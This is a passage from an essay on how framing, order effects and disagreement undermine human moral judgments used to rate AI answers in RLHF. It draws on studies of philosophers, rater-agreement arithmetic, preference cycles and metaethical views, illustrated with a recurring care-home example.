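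In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to find conditions under which philosophers would do better. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease was about to kill 800 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, while another had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes described by how many would die. The table combines the results with those from a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, and covers only the first version each person saw.

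| Chose the riskier programme | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| When the text described deaths | 79% | 83% |
| When the text described lives saved | 32% | 43% |

The gap of 47 points implies that the wording would change the answers of at least 47 per cent of such philosophers. Whichever programme was right, their average accuracy was at most about 56 per cent. If the riskier programme was right, they chose correctly 79 per cent of the time with one wording and 32 per cent with the other. If the safer programme was right, their average accuracy was about 44 per cent. However, both programmes save 200 people on average, so perhaps neither choice was wrong and the wording only swayed philosophers between equally good options.

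Order mattered in the trolley cases too. Among all participants, 24 per cent gave pushing the man and flipping the switch the same moral rating when they read about the switch first, compared with 45 per cent when they read about it second. Half the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before seeing the question. This did not reduce the effect of order or wording. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected than the rest.

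In the 2012 experiment, the order of the cases also influenced whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means to an end as worse than harming them as a side effect. In 2015 that influence did not reappear, and about 60 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine whichever case they saw first. Philosophers' general principles may therefore be steadier than their judgments of cases, although their views on another principle in the same experiment did shift with the cases they had read.

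Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, compared moral philosophers with lay people on five known biases. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that will draw it towards a fisherman. Some participants judged whether he should do something that would save the swimmers, and others whether he should do something that would kill the fisherman. Over all five scenarios, wording affected both groups. The effect was smaller for the philosophers, but chance could explain that difference.

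When each scenario was analysed separately, only a version of the disease problem had a statistically significant effect on the philosophers, while both that and the shark scenario affected lay people. Wiegmann accepts that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. The philosophers may have a real advantage in some cases, but Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can tell which ones without empirical research.

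All these experiments measured stability, because nobody had a list of correct answers. Unstable judgments do show that something has gone wrong, since if order is irrelevant, someone who treats the trolley cases alike in one order and differently in the other cannot be right both times. But an unstable judge may still be better than a novice. Bach notes that chess masters will often abandon a correct solution after working on an unrelated problem, and they still understand chess far better than beginners. Stable judgments would prove even less, because a rater who recommends the care home for every parent, however the developer words the question, is also stable.

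A developer has little reason to defer to an ethicist's quick verdict as it would to a physician's opinion about a dose. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that people are wary of deferring on moral questions for the same reason they are wary of deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are. The ethicist's reasons may be more useful than the verdict, because others can examine them.

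### What agreement between raters can tell us

Two raters who disagree about the care home may have misread the question, expected different risks or given different weight to the mother's independence. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a summary of a textbook chapter on RLHF, warns that low agreement between raters can hide real differences in values. HealthBench's physicians and GDPval's professional graders also disagreed among themselves, but neither project's figures separate differences in values from errors about facts.

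Suppose 60 per cent of raters always favour the mother's wishes and 40 per cent always favour her safety. Two raters picked at random will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50 per cent expected if they tossed coins. But if the developer asks again a month later, every rater will give the same answer as before, while people tossing coins would do so only about half the time. Repeating the question can therefore help to separate settled views from carelessness. A rater with a settled but mistaken belief about falls would also repeat an answer, so the developer should ask for the forecasts separately.

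RLHF normally discards this information. With the Bradley–Terry equation, a 60–40 split gives the more popular answer a score about 0.4 higher, whether the minority made a mistake, held different values or chose at random. Training then pushes the model towards the majority's answer for every user, including those who share the minority's values.

Sometimes there isn't even a majority view to follow. Suppose the mother could move to a care home, stay at home with a paid carer or live with her daughter, and that three equally large groups of raters rank the options differently:

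| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Care home | Paid carer | Daughter |
| B | Paid carer | Daughter | Care home |
| C | Daughter | Care home | Paid carer |

Two-thirds of raters prefer the care home to the carer, two-thirds prefer the carer to the daughter, and two-thirds prefer the daughter to the care home. A reward model fitted to these choices would give all three options the same score, as it would if raters had no preference among them. Lambert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's more general proof from 1950 that no way of combining individual rankings can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness in every case.

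High agreement doesn't prove an answer right either, because raters can share a bias. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the riskier programme when the text described deaths, and 68 per cent chose the safer one when it described lives saved. A developer who used only one wording would have seen a clear majority and no sign that the other wording would reverse it. Similarly, if most raters of the care home answers were about the daughter's age, they might agree on what she owes her mother, while a panel of people in their eighties might disagree with nearly all of them.

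### Whether "wicked" applies to values

Calling an environment wicked seems to imply that there are right lessons, since a wicked environment teaches wrong ones. With the lens model, researchers can use a rater's answers to estimate how much weight the rater gives to safety and independence, and how consistently the rater applies those weights. But without correct answers for comparison, they cannot calculate the rater's accuracy, the predictability of the task or how well the rater's weights match the best ones. Stock picking is different because, although it is unpredictable, the price eventually rises or falls and everyone can see who was right.

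Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, rating answers for rightness is a wicked environment by the definition used here, because the feedback that would reveal the truth is missing. The feedback that raters do get, such as the approval of other raters, may also be misleading, but that is hard to tell without already knowing whether the other raters are right. Realism also doesn't guarantee that intuition can detect moral truths, as the philosopher Alastair Norcross pointed out in a comment on Horvath and Wiegmann's article.

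Anti-realists deny that such independent moral truths exist, and some of them hold that moral judgments express attitudes and are neither true nor false. On this view, there is no correct weight to give the mother's safety, so experience cannot teach someone the wrong weight. The terms "kind" and "wicked" therefore don't apply to the value judgment, though the forecasts that go with it can still be mistaken.

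Others think that what is right for people depends on what they would accept after careful reflection. On this view, raters can be wrong by their own standards. A rater who has 15 minutes for each task and whose colleagues always favour caution might learn to recommend the care home every time, even though an hour's thought would lead them to give more weight to the mother's wishes. Horvath makes a similar point in reply to a reader who thinks that intuitions only reveal our commitments, arguing that we can be mistaken about our own commitments and that biases can stop us from seeing what they are.

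If the right answer depends on a community's standards, raters can get feedback, but it has to come from that community. Raters who learned to judge answers where most frail parents live with their children may give poor guidance to users in a place where care homes are ordinary. Researchers could detect this mismatch between the learning setting and the target setting by surveying both places.
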